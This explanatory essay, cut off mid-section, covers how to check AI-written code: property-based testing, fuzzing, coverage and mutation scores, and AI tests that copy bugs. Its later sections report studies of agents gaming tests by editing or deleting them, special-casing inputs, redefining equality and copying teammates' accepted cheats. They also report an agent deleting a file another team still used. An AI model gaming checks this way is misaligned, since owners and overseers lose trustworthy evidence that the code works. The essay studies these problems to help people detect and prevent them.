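In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) counted bugs. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages. It read the code and documentation, proposed rules that the code was meant to obey, and wrote Hypothesis tests for them. It then had to decide whether each failure was due to the code or the test, and check that each passing test was meaningful.

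The check on passing tests could be useful. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* describes a test that passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapping, the test failed and exposed a bug.

The agent produced 984 bug reports at a cost of $5,474. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. The share of valid bugs may be lower across the full set, because the 50 came from the 80% of reports that the model had ranked highest. The reviewers also often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Under a stricter ranking, 18 of the top 21 reports were valid.

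Maaz and colleagues estimate the cost at $9.93 per valid bug, which includes the model but not the people who sort real bugs from false ones. In a later phase, experts spent an average of an hour on each candidate bug.

Some of the bugs produced wrong answers without causing a crash. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These should never be negative, but a rounding problem sometimes made them so. In another package, a function for splitting a collection into pieces returned the first piece over and over. The agent caught this by checking whether the pieces added up to the original.

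The researchers reported five bugs to the packages' maintainers, who accepted fixes for three. One of the others was a mistake by the agent, which had found that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended and came from differences between calendars. An agent can infer a sensible rule from a function's name, but only the maintainers can say whether the function should follow it.

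These agents probably did better than Luu's because their instructions were much more detailed. Their prompt listed types of rule to look for, required evidence for each and explained how to triage failures. They also only had to find bugs in existing code, whereas Luu's agents had to write a whole compression program. But Maaz and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one that just read the code for bugs, so the study doesn't show how much property-based testing itself contributed.

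### Crashes and wrong answers

Without a stronger oracle, fuzzing finds crashes and hangs. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used fuzzing this way to compare human and AI code. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents rewrite ten Linux utilities in C from the manuals. They then fuzzed the AI versions and the established ones with random bytes and with AFL++, a popular coverage-guided fuzzer.

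Fuzzing exposed 19 distinct failures in the established versions and five in the AI versions. Four of the five came from shared libraries or from a problem that the established version also had. The fifth came from an inefficient method in the AI's own code, which took more than ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file without line breaks. AFL++ found all seven hangs and ten of the 17 crashes. The old method of feeding programs random bytes found the other seven crashes, three of them in a program that AFL++ couldn't run because the program needs a terminal.

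Even this simple oracle requires some judgement. The calculator `dc` appeared to hang on a short input because it was computing a number with hundreds of thousands of digits, and it would have finished with enough time and memory. A crash can also be a false alarm if the fuzzer calls a function in a way that the program never would. *SAFuzz* (2026) notes that this often happens with test programs that OSS-Fuzz-Gen writes using language models.

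A program can crash less often without being better. The AI version of the shell `dash` avoided one crash by rejecting a construct that the original tries to process. The AI version of the file-transfer program `tnftp` avoided another by silently discarding accented letters typed at its prompt. Both count as improvements if the oracle detects only crashes.

The AI version of `make`, which builds software from source code, is a more serious example. It passed all its agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. Repairing it took about another week. Fuzzing that checks only for crashes could not have exposed the missing features if `make` had reported an error and stopped.

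With a stronger oracle, fuzzing can find wrong answers too, but only those that the oracle rules out. To find the shop's missing discount at €100, the fuzzer needs an oracle that includes the discount, and it must try exactly €100.00. If it picks totals at random between one cent and €1,000, that amount comes up once in 100,000 tests on average. About 69,000 tests give a 50% chance of finding the fault, and a computer can run that many in less than a second.

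## What test coverage does and does not show

Because a computer can run so many tests so quickly, their number is a poor guide to how thorough they are. Developers more often look at coverage, which has three common versions:

- **Line coverage** is the share of lines that the tests run. Researchers often count statements instead, which usually gives a similar figure.
- **Branch coverage** is the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach. An `if` has two branches, one for a true condition and one for a false one.
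- **Path coverage** is the share of complete routes through the code, from start to finish.

The €200 order that gave the discount function full line coverage covers only one of its two branches. Adding a €50 order covers the other branch. The function makes only one decision, so the two orders also cover both paths through it. Larger programs have far more paths than branches. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions in a row have 40 branches and more than a million paths. Two tests could cover all 40 branches, but each test follows only one path. Loops add still more paths, so full path coverage is impossible in practice for most real software.

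### Full coverage of a faulty program

Suppose the shop shows each product's average rating, using this function:

```python
def average(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Suppose a one-line function averages a product's ratings by dividing their sum by how many there are. A test that gives it ratings of 2, 4 and 6 and expects 4 passes, and covers the function's only line and only path. But for a new product with no ratings, the function divides by zero, which may crash the product page.

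AI-written tests often leave out edge cases such as empty inputs and negative numbers. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. The tests tried an empty input in only 38.8% of the cases where a function accepted text or a collection, and a negative number in 23.8% of the cases where one was possible. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the analysis couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the inputs.

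The second example checks whether a customer may buy wine:

```python
def may_buy_wine(age):
    if age >= 18:
        return True
    return False
```

Tests with ages 10 and 30 cover every line, branch and path. They would also pass if the programmer had written `age > 18` by mistake, which would make the shop refuse customers who are exactly 18.

Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, give a similar example with a wider gap. Their function sorts people into five weight categories by body mass index but starts "overweight" at 21 instead of 25. Five tests, one for each category, cover every branch and path, and all pass. Someone who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 75 kg has an index of about 23, so the function wrongly calls them overweight.

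The third example is a missing feature, so there is no code to show. Suppose the owner asked for a way to cancel an order within half an hour, and the agent forgot to write it. Coverage counts only lines that exist, so the omission doesn't lower it. Deleting a feature can even raise it. If the tests run 900 of a program's 1,000 lines, coverage is 90%, and removing the other 100 lines brings it to 100%. Someone has to compare the program with the request to notice that cancellation is missing.

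### Planting faults to check the tests

Coverage also counts a line as covered when a test runs it but ignores the result. Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails, the mutant is "killed". Otherwise it has "survived", which usually means the tests wouldn't detect that fault.

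Here are four possible mutants of the wine check:

| Condition in place of `age >= 18` | Tests with 10 and 30 | With 18 added | With 17 added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| `age < 18` | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| `age > 18` | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| `age >= 17` | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| `age > 17` | Survives | Survives | Survives |

No test can kill the last mutant if ages are whole numbers, because "over 17" and "18 or over" then mean the same thing. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score:

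mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The original two tests therefore score 1 out of 3, although they have full coverage. Adding a test for age 18 raises the score to 2 out of 3, and adding one for age 17 raises it to 3. Mutation testing can also expose badly chosen test data, such as the palindromes that Luu's agents used, because a mutant that skips the bit reversal would still pass those tests.

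A model can use surviving mutants to choose what to test next. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 tested the exact boundary value in 50% of cases when the prompt only asked for tests. Planning the tests first raised this to 95%, and adding a summary of the surviving mutants raised it to 100%, so most of the improvement came from planning.

### The limits of a mutation score

No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, and checking by hand is slow. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that a mutant was equivalent if the project's whole test suite failed to kill it. They therefore classed 35% of the mutants in one project as equivalent, and 0.4% in another. Some of the 35% were probably real faults that the tests missed.

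Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time. For Closure, a JavaScript compiler, the tool in that study made 30,779 mutants. If the full test suite took one minute, running it on every mutant would take about three weeks. Tools can save much of this time by running only the tests that reach the changed line.

The planted faults may also differ from those that programmers and agents make. A tool can change `>=` to `>`, but it can't reproduce a misunderstanding of what the owner wanted. It may also plant few or no faults in some kinds of code. Shi and colleagues found that PIT, a popular tool for Java, made mutants for only 45% of the blocks that handle errors. When they emptied such blocks themselves, the AI-written tests detected the change only 10% of the time.

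Perhaps the most serious limit of mutation testing is that it treats the current program as correct. Suppose a program should allow sales to anyone aged 18 or over, but an agent writes `age > 18`, along with tests that expect a refusal at 18 and a sale at 19. These tests would kill the mutant `age >= 18`, which is the correct version. The suite could get a perfect mutation score while confirming the agent's mistake.

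Restoring a past bug avoids some of these problems, because the fault is real and somebody has already decided what the right behaviour is. In the article *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, a company describes running AI-written tests on versions of its own product with and without an old bug. For one feature, a suite of 20 scripts and a suite of five both passed on the good version, but only one suite detected the bug. The evaluation covered just two features, so it can't show how often this happens. About half of the fixes the company tried undoing made no difference to behaviour, so this method also has an equivalent-mutant problem.

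### Whether coverage predicts how many faults tests find

A test suite can't find a fault in code it never runs, so we might expect suites with higher coverage to find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes examined this in five large Java programs. They made 31,000 smaller suites of three to 3,000 tests by drawing at random from each program's own suite, and used mutants as the faults.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, suites with more coverage usually killed more mutants. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the suite with more coverage always kills more mutants and 0 if there is no relationship. But larger suites tend to have more coverage and kill more mutants because they contain more tests. When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation fell. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero.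 For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. The researchers concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested code but is a poor target.

Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion at the same conference. They pointed out that developers seldom choose between many suites for one program and usually want to know how good their only suite is. So they compared suites from many open-source projects and found that statement coverage predicted mutation scores best. Allowing for the number of tests did not improve the prediction.

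Researchers also disagreed about whether mutants are a good stand-in for real faults. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults and found a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and detecting the faults. Papadakis and colleagues (2018) found that the correlation became weak or negligible when they compared test suites of equal size.

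Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to settle both disputes in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Their co-authors included Holmes, so both sides of the coverage dispute took part. They argue that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading. Developers write a test to reach something untested, not to reach a set number of tests, and each such test raises both the coverage and the size of the suite. Holding the size fixed therefore removes much of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

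Their statistical objection applies mainly to the 2018 study, which recorded only whether a suite detected a particular fault. If nearly every suite detects it, there is little variation for a mutation score to predict. Of the 6,068 tests available for one fault in Closure, 23 could detect it. A suite made up of a random tenth of those tests would detect the fault about 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues calculated that the correlation then couldn't exceed 0.56, even if mutation scores were as informative as possible. A reader who didn't know about this limit might mistake a strong relationship for a weak one.

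Chen and colleagues then followed a process closer to ordinary practice. For each of 231 real faults, they added tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage. These suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants killed, until no remaining test could increase coverage. After that, it was best to switch to choosing by mutants killed. This seems the most useful result in the dispute, because it shows that coverage is a sensible way to choose the next test even if the final percentage is a poor measure of quality.

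All 231 faults come from Defects4J, a widely used collection of bugs from open-source Java projects. Krafczyk and Schmid (2026), in *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, found 21.6% of the 835 defects in one version of Defects4J unsuitable for automatic repair experiments, partly because some tests gave inconsistent results. Repair experiments have stricter requirements than coverage studies, so these defects may have little effect on the coverage results.

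### Coverage and mutation scores of AI-written tests

AI-written test suites can have high coverage and still check very little. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports extreme cases in which suites reached 100% coverage but had a mutation score of only 4%, meaning they detected only 4% of the small changes deliberately made to the code. Smaller gaps appear elsewhere. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLMSuite, a test generator that uses a language model, improved branch coverage by 15.27% over EvoSuite, an older generator, but improved mutation score by less.

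A test can also be useful without raising coverage. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a study at Meta in which many of the accepted AI-written tests added no line coverage but substantially improved the mutation score. A developer who kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them.

The largest comparison with real bugs is by Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a fixed version. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

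The models first wrote tests from the fixed code. Models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and the correlation was the same for mutation scores. This comparison had only 13 data points, with two of the models counted twice because they ran both with and without extended reasoning. Within a single model, the correlation between coverage and bugs detected was typically below 0.2. Coverage might therefore help someone choose between models, but it would be little help in comparing batches of tests from the same model.

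When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage had only a weak relationship with detecting the bug, even when comparing different models. One reason is that a model may take the faulty behaviour as intended and write a test that expects it. The weak relationship matters more for coding agents than the 0.86 does, because an agent testing its own new code can't assume the code is correct. Mutation scores don't help either, because mutation testing needs tests that pass on the original code, which excludes any test that exposes its bug. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at working out what faulty code was meant to do.

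### What a run without failures supports

Coverage depends on the code, but testers can estimate how often a program fails without examining its code. If the program fails on a proportion p of real orders, n independent random orders all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, as in the fuzzing calculation.

To get an upper limit on p, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

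(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the answer is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

After 3,000 orders without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That still allows for as many as 100 wrong bills in a year with 100,000 orders. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the shop would need three million clean orders. The calculation also depends on checking every bill, because an unnoticed overcharge would be counted as a success.

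The rule doesn't work for hand-picked tests. A developer could test 3,000 orders of €50 and €200 without learning anything about orders of exactly €100. Fraser and Walkinshaw make the same point about a related statistical method, which assumes that testers draw inputs at random from a fixed distribution. Tests picked to reach every branch don't meet that condition. They may be better than random orders at finding faults, but they give no basis for estimating how often customers will encounter a fault.

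The limit can also become invalid when customers change their behaviour. Suppose one order in 5,000 comes to exactly €100. A random sample of 3,000 orders has about a 55% chance of containing none, so the faulty discount function could easily pass. If the shop then starts selling €100 gift cards and one order in ten comes to exactly that amount, the failure rate rises to 10%, a hundred times the calculated limit, even though the code has not changed.

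Changes to the code cause a similar problem, because the 3,000 orders are evidence about the version that processed them. If a coding agent then rewrites the checkout, the count should restart at zero unless there is good reason to think the change can't affect the bill.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has yet to find

Fuzzing raises a related question, which is how likely the next input is to make the program do something new. The Good-Turing estimate gives an answer from the behaviours that have appeared only once. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n runs, then

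probability that the next run shows something new ≈ f₁/n

Each run follows one path through the program, so a tester can treat each path as a separate behaviour. Suppose a fuzzer has tried 100,000 random inputs, and 40 paths have each appeared only once. The estimated probability that the next run follows a new path is 40/100,000, or 1 in 2,500.

This works because the next run should be about as likely to find a new path as a randomly chosen earlier run would have been if it had come last. A run moved to the end would find a new path only if no other run had taken that path, which is true of exactly 40 of the 100,000 runs, so the chance is about 40 in 100,000.

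This can help a tester decide when to stop, but like the 3/n rule, the simple formula can be wrong if the inputs change, and coverage-guided fuzzers change them deliberately. It also leaves out inputs that the generator never produces, such as the encoder's runs of ten if the generator stops at nine.

An input can also reveal a new fault without following a new path. In the discount function, an order of €100 follows the same path as one of €50. After a thousand random orders, the fuzzer will almost certainly have followed both paths many times. The estimate is then zero, but the function still charges the wrong price at €100.

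Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage. If no test runs the refund code, no test can detect a fault in it, and the developer knows where to start adding tests. High coverage means that the tests run most of the code, but it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

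## Keeping the tests independent of the code

Passing even a thorough test suite is evidence that a program is correct only if a faulty program would have failed. A faulty program can pass if whoever writes the tests copies the expected answers from the code, or if whoever writes the code shapes it to fit the tests. Both mistakes are easy to make when one agent writes the code and the tests.

### Tests that repeat the bug

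Suppose the owner asks an agent to add tests for the shop's discount function, which wrongly gives no discount on an order of exactly €100. The agent reads the comparison, works out that a €100 order costs €100, and writes this:

```python
def test_order_of_exactly_100():
    assert amount_due(100, 0) == 100
```

The test passes. It checks the boundary, which is good practice, but its expected result matches what the code does instead of what the owner wanted. This is worse than having no test, because if someone later corrects the comparison, the test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

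*Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken* (Zilberfeld, 2026) describes a function that checks whether a payment card has expired. A card marked 09/26 is valid until the end of September 2026, but the function treated it as expired from 2 September. One of the AI-written tests required the card to be expired on 16 September.

Older test generators such as EvoSuite are designed to record whatever the program currently does. In *Do LLMs generate test oracles that capture the actual or the expected*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) examined whether language models would do better. They showed GPT-3.5 Turbo code and tests from 24 Java projects and asked whether each test's expected result was right. When it was, the model agreed in 41% to 46% of cases, depending on how much context it had. When the researchers put a fault in the code, the model agreed with correct expected results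 less often, by eight to nine percentage points. The code did influence the model's answers, but the model did worse than random guessing even when the code was correct, and it is now long out of date.

Later work found the same tendency. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) cites a study in which tests written from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

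Charoosaei and colleagues then measured the problem in large projects. They took 145 pull requests from three Python libraries and planted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both versions.

| Result of the AI-written test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
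| Passes only on the faulty code (repeats the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that repeated the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In practice the ratio would be worse, because the usual tools keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they would discard the tests that revealed the fault.

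In one case from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function caused an error. The AI-written test passed only if that error occurred. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that repeated a fault checked for an error of some kind, so someone skimming AI-written tests might start with tests that check for errors.

Charoosaei and colleagues also found that 83% to 91% of these tests still repeated the fault at the end of the project history they studied. The researchers put the same fault back into each later version, which made the tests unlikely to start failing, so these rates are less alarming than they seem. The projects' own later tests are more informative, and would have exposed the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The faults were artificial, and a stronger model than Haiku 4.5, which is small,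 may copy fewer of them.

### Seeing a test fail

Seemann argues that a test is also code and needs some evidence that it works. A programmer gets this evidence by watching the test fail. If the test is written before the feature, it should fail at first and pass once the feature exists. A model that writes tests for finished code skips this step, and all of its tests may pass from the start. Seemann suggests breaking the code on purpose, checking that the test fails, and undoing the change. Mutation testing automates much the same check.

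Deliberately breaking the code exposes tests that don't check anything. *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?* (Zilberfeld, 2026) describes a test that was meant to recreate a race condition (a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first) but never triggered it.

But a test with a wrong expected answer can also fail when the code is deliberately changed, as the age tests did when a mutant happened to be the correct program.

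Writing the test first gives better protection here. Before the shop has any discount, its program charges €100 for a €100 order. A test that expects €90 fails, which shows that the discount still has to be built. The mistaken test, which expects €100, passes before anyone has written the discount, which should make the programmer suspicious.

### Code written to fit the tests

An agent can also make good tests unreliable by trying to pass them instead of doing what the owner asked. It may special-case inputs, for example by returning €180 whenever the total is €200 because the tests check that total. It may also edit or delete a failing test, or stop as soon as the tests pass and leave the rest of the work undone.

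Editing a test is sometimes legitimate, because a failed run shows that something is wrong but not whether the fault is in the code or the test. If nobody checks, the agent decides which is at fault. In one build, Zilberfeld found that the agent had declared a test wrong and rewritten it seven times.

To measure cheating cleanly, researchers need tasks that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made such tasks by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written description. For example, a test might require 3 where the description implies 2. Agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

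On SWE-bench problems with one altered answer, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated in 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. On short programming puzzles with one altered answer, GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9% of cases. Besides editing tests and special-casing inputs, some agents counted how often a test called a function so that the function could return different answers for the same input. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

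On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time with one that told it to stop and point out flawed tests. On the larger SWE-bench problems, stricter wording only reduced its cheating from 66% to 54%.

These rates are most relevant when a project's tests contain a mistake or the task is too hard for the agent to solve honestly. They don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

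Newer models vary widely in how often they reward hack. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that ran models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the seven lowest all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The scenarios cover agents' work in general, so the figures can't be compared directly with ImpossibleBench's. In one scenario, for example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. Still, the results suggest that a team can avoid much of the problem by its choice of model.

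### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

Stopping too early is harder to recognise than editing a test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving agents 30 programs to write, from a JSON reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

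Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden tests. The agent had written a separate routine for each feature, and the routines couldn't share the information needed for queries that combined features. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores tended to be on the largest programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size was only a rough predictor.

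SpecBench calls this difference the "reward hacking gap", which seems too strong a name. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Combining features is also harder than building them one at a time, so a faulty program written without any attempt to game the tests would show a gap too. The cause hardly matters to someone relying on the program, because the visible tests have overstated how well it works either way.

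### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so one agent can copy another's cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with ImpossibleBench problems, in which one visible test was wrong. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to abort if they couldn't do the task as specified.

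When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions. The record automatically labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison could exaggerate the effect. An agent saw a cheat only if a teammate had already produced one, which is more likely on problems where cheating is easy. But Vaid also ran experiments with prepared records, varying the number of accepted cheats. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

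The rule for acceptance increased cheating even without an example. When lone agents were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not told this.

Rejecting a cheat afterwards gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated. Perhaps the rejected code showed them how to get past a test that honest code couldn't pass. A warning also helped less if it came after the cheat had been accepted. When an honest teammate warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

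Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Most of the experiments used a single model, and every task had one faulty test, so the rates may be lower in teams whose tests are sound. Still, a project's shared code is full of examples that an automated check has accepted, and new agents read that code before they start.

### What each remedy costs

Hiding the tests makes it much harder to tailor code to them. In ImpossibleBench, it cut cheating almost to zero, because an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. But agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, possible tasks. The tests also have to be kept out of the agents' reach, which is why StrongDM often stored its scenarios outside the codebase. Agents may still find other shortcuts. On ProgramBench, some looked up the original source code when they had internet access. A hidden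 test must also not require anything that the request leaves open, or it will reject correct programs.

A less restrictive option is to let the agent read and run the tests but not change them. Zhong and colleagues found that this restored performance on ordinary tasks and worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. It doesn't prevent special-casing, though, and it leaves the agent stuck if a test really is wrong. Letting agents stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. It also requires a person to be available to answer.

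Neither measure prevents copied answers, so the tests need an author who hasn't relied on the code. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes AugmenTest, a tool that works out expected results from documentation and developers' comments without access to the implementation. Another tool, Nexus, assigns different agents to write the expected results and review them. Separate authors use more computing time, and someone has to settle their disagreements. Two agents running on the same model may also misread a request in the same way, much as Luu's agents repeated their own bugs in differential testing. A different model or a person is therefore probably a better second author.

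Tests written before the code can't copy it. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected answers for ten real bugs using only a written requirement, and their answers matched the requirement more closely than they matched the program. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the researchers wrote each requirement after comparing the buggy code with the fix, so they knew which detail mattered. A shop owner who asks for "10% off large orders", by contrast, hasn't said whether a €100 order qualifies. Someone must settle such details before writing the tests, and some will change once people try the program.

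Generating new random inputs for each test run makes a table of memorised answers useless. But the expected answers then have to come from a reference program or a general rule, and important boundaries such as €100 still need fixed tests.

### How a hidden suite wears out

A hidden suite gradually stops being hidden if its results keep going back to the agent. Suppose customers can place 10,000 kinds of order and the shop's program charges the wrong amount for 1,000 of them. A hidden suite tests 100 kinds, chosen at random, and about ten fail. The team sends those failures to the agent, which adds a special case for each.

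The program now passes the whole suite but still gets 990 kinds of order wrong. Its score has risen from 90% to 100%, but its true success rate has risen only from 90% to 90.1%. If the agent had found one wrong comparison behind all the failures, it might have used the same feedback to repair all 1,000. The old suite gives a perfect score in both cases. Another random sample of 100 would show the difference, because about ten tests would fail after the special-casing and none after the real repair.

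Reporting only the score, and not which tests failed, slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose an agent submits 100 versions of the program, each getting a different random tenth of orders wrong. Any one version has only about a 0.8% chance of passing 97 or more of the 100 tests, but there is about a 54% chance that at least one will. A team that keeps the highest-scoring version could easily believe the program gets 97% of orders right when it gets only 90% right.

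Choosing by score had a more extreme result in SpecBench. Search software repeatedly prompted an agent for a better C compiler and kept the candidate with the highest score on the visible tests. One candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software instead selected a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

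A team can keep a hidden test suite useful for longer by running it rarely and replacing any test whose failure the agent has seen. It can also keep a final set that nobody runs until release. These measures require writing more tests. A published suite can become less reliable even if agents get no feedback from it, because its answers may enter models' training data, which is a concern with SWE-bench.

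### Visible tests for the work, hidden tests for the verdict

There is some evidence that visible tests make agents more productive, which is a reason not to hide all of them. Performance dropped when tests were hidden, and Zhong and colleagues also found that letting agents see their failures and resubmit raised success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. However, the same change raised cheating on the impossible versions from 33% to 38%.

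More visible tests can improve the program itself. When SpecBench added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for the database task, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. Nobody could have told these outcomes apart without hidden tests.

It therefore makes sense to use both visible and hidden tests. The agent develops the program against the visible tests, and the team runs the hidden ones at the end. This keeps most of the productivity and prevents the agent from tailoring its code to the final check.

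The arrangement is harder to maintain when the program fails the hidden tests. If the team sends the failing tests back to the agent, they are no longer hidden, but if it sends back only the word "rejected", the agent has to guess what went wrong. A reasonable compromise is to describe the fault in the owner's terms, such as "orders exactly at the threshold get the wrong price", then move the failed test to the visible suite and write a new hidden one.

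The hidden tests also need the right expected answers. If an agent copied those answers from faulty code, hiding the tests could prolong the mistake, since fewer people would read them. At least one person who knows what the owner asked for should check the answers before anyone hides the tests.

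## How often tests give the wrong verdict

A hidden test suite can give the wrong verdict even if somebody has checked its expected answers. It might accept a wrong program (a false acceptance), as tests with only €50 and €200 orders accept the faulty discount function. It might also reject a correct program (a false rejection), for example because a test calls a helper function by a name that the agent had no reason to choose.

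A suite therefore has two error rates: the share of wrong programs that pass and the share of correct programs that fail. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a suite that fails every program never passes a wrong one but also fails every correct one.

To measure these rates, researchers need to know which programs are correct, but they have no perfect way to find out. They compare programs with the developers' fix, write more tests, or ask experts or language models to judge them. These methods can give very different error rates for the same test suite.

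### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that developers have since resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. SWE-bench then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees:

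- **Tests that must start passing.** These fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, known as the reference patch.
- **Tests that must keep passing.** These regression tests pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken something else.

A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both groups.

OpenAI released a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). To select it, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions. In the median problem, one test must start passing and 50 must keep passing, according to *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026).

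Often a single test is the only evidence that a patch fixes the issue. Suppose the issue is that a shop gives no discount at €100, and the new test checks that a €100 order costs €90. An agent could add a special case for exactly €100 and accidentally remove the discount from orders between €100 and €150. The patch would still pass if the older tests only tried €50 and €200.

### Passing patches that differ from the reference

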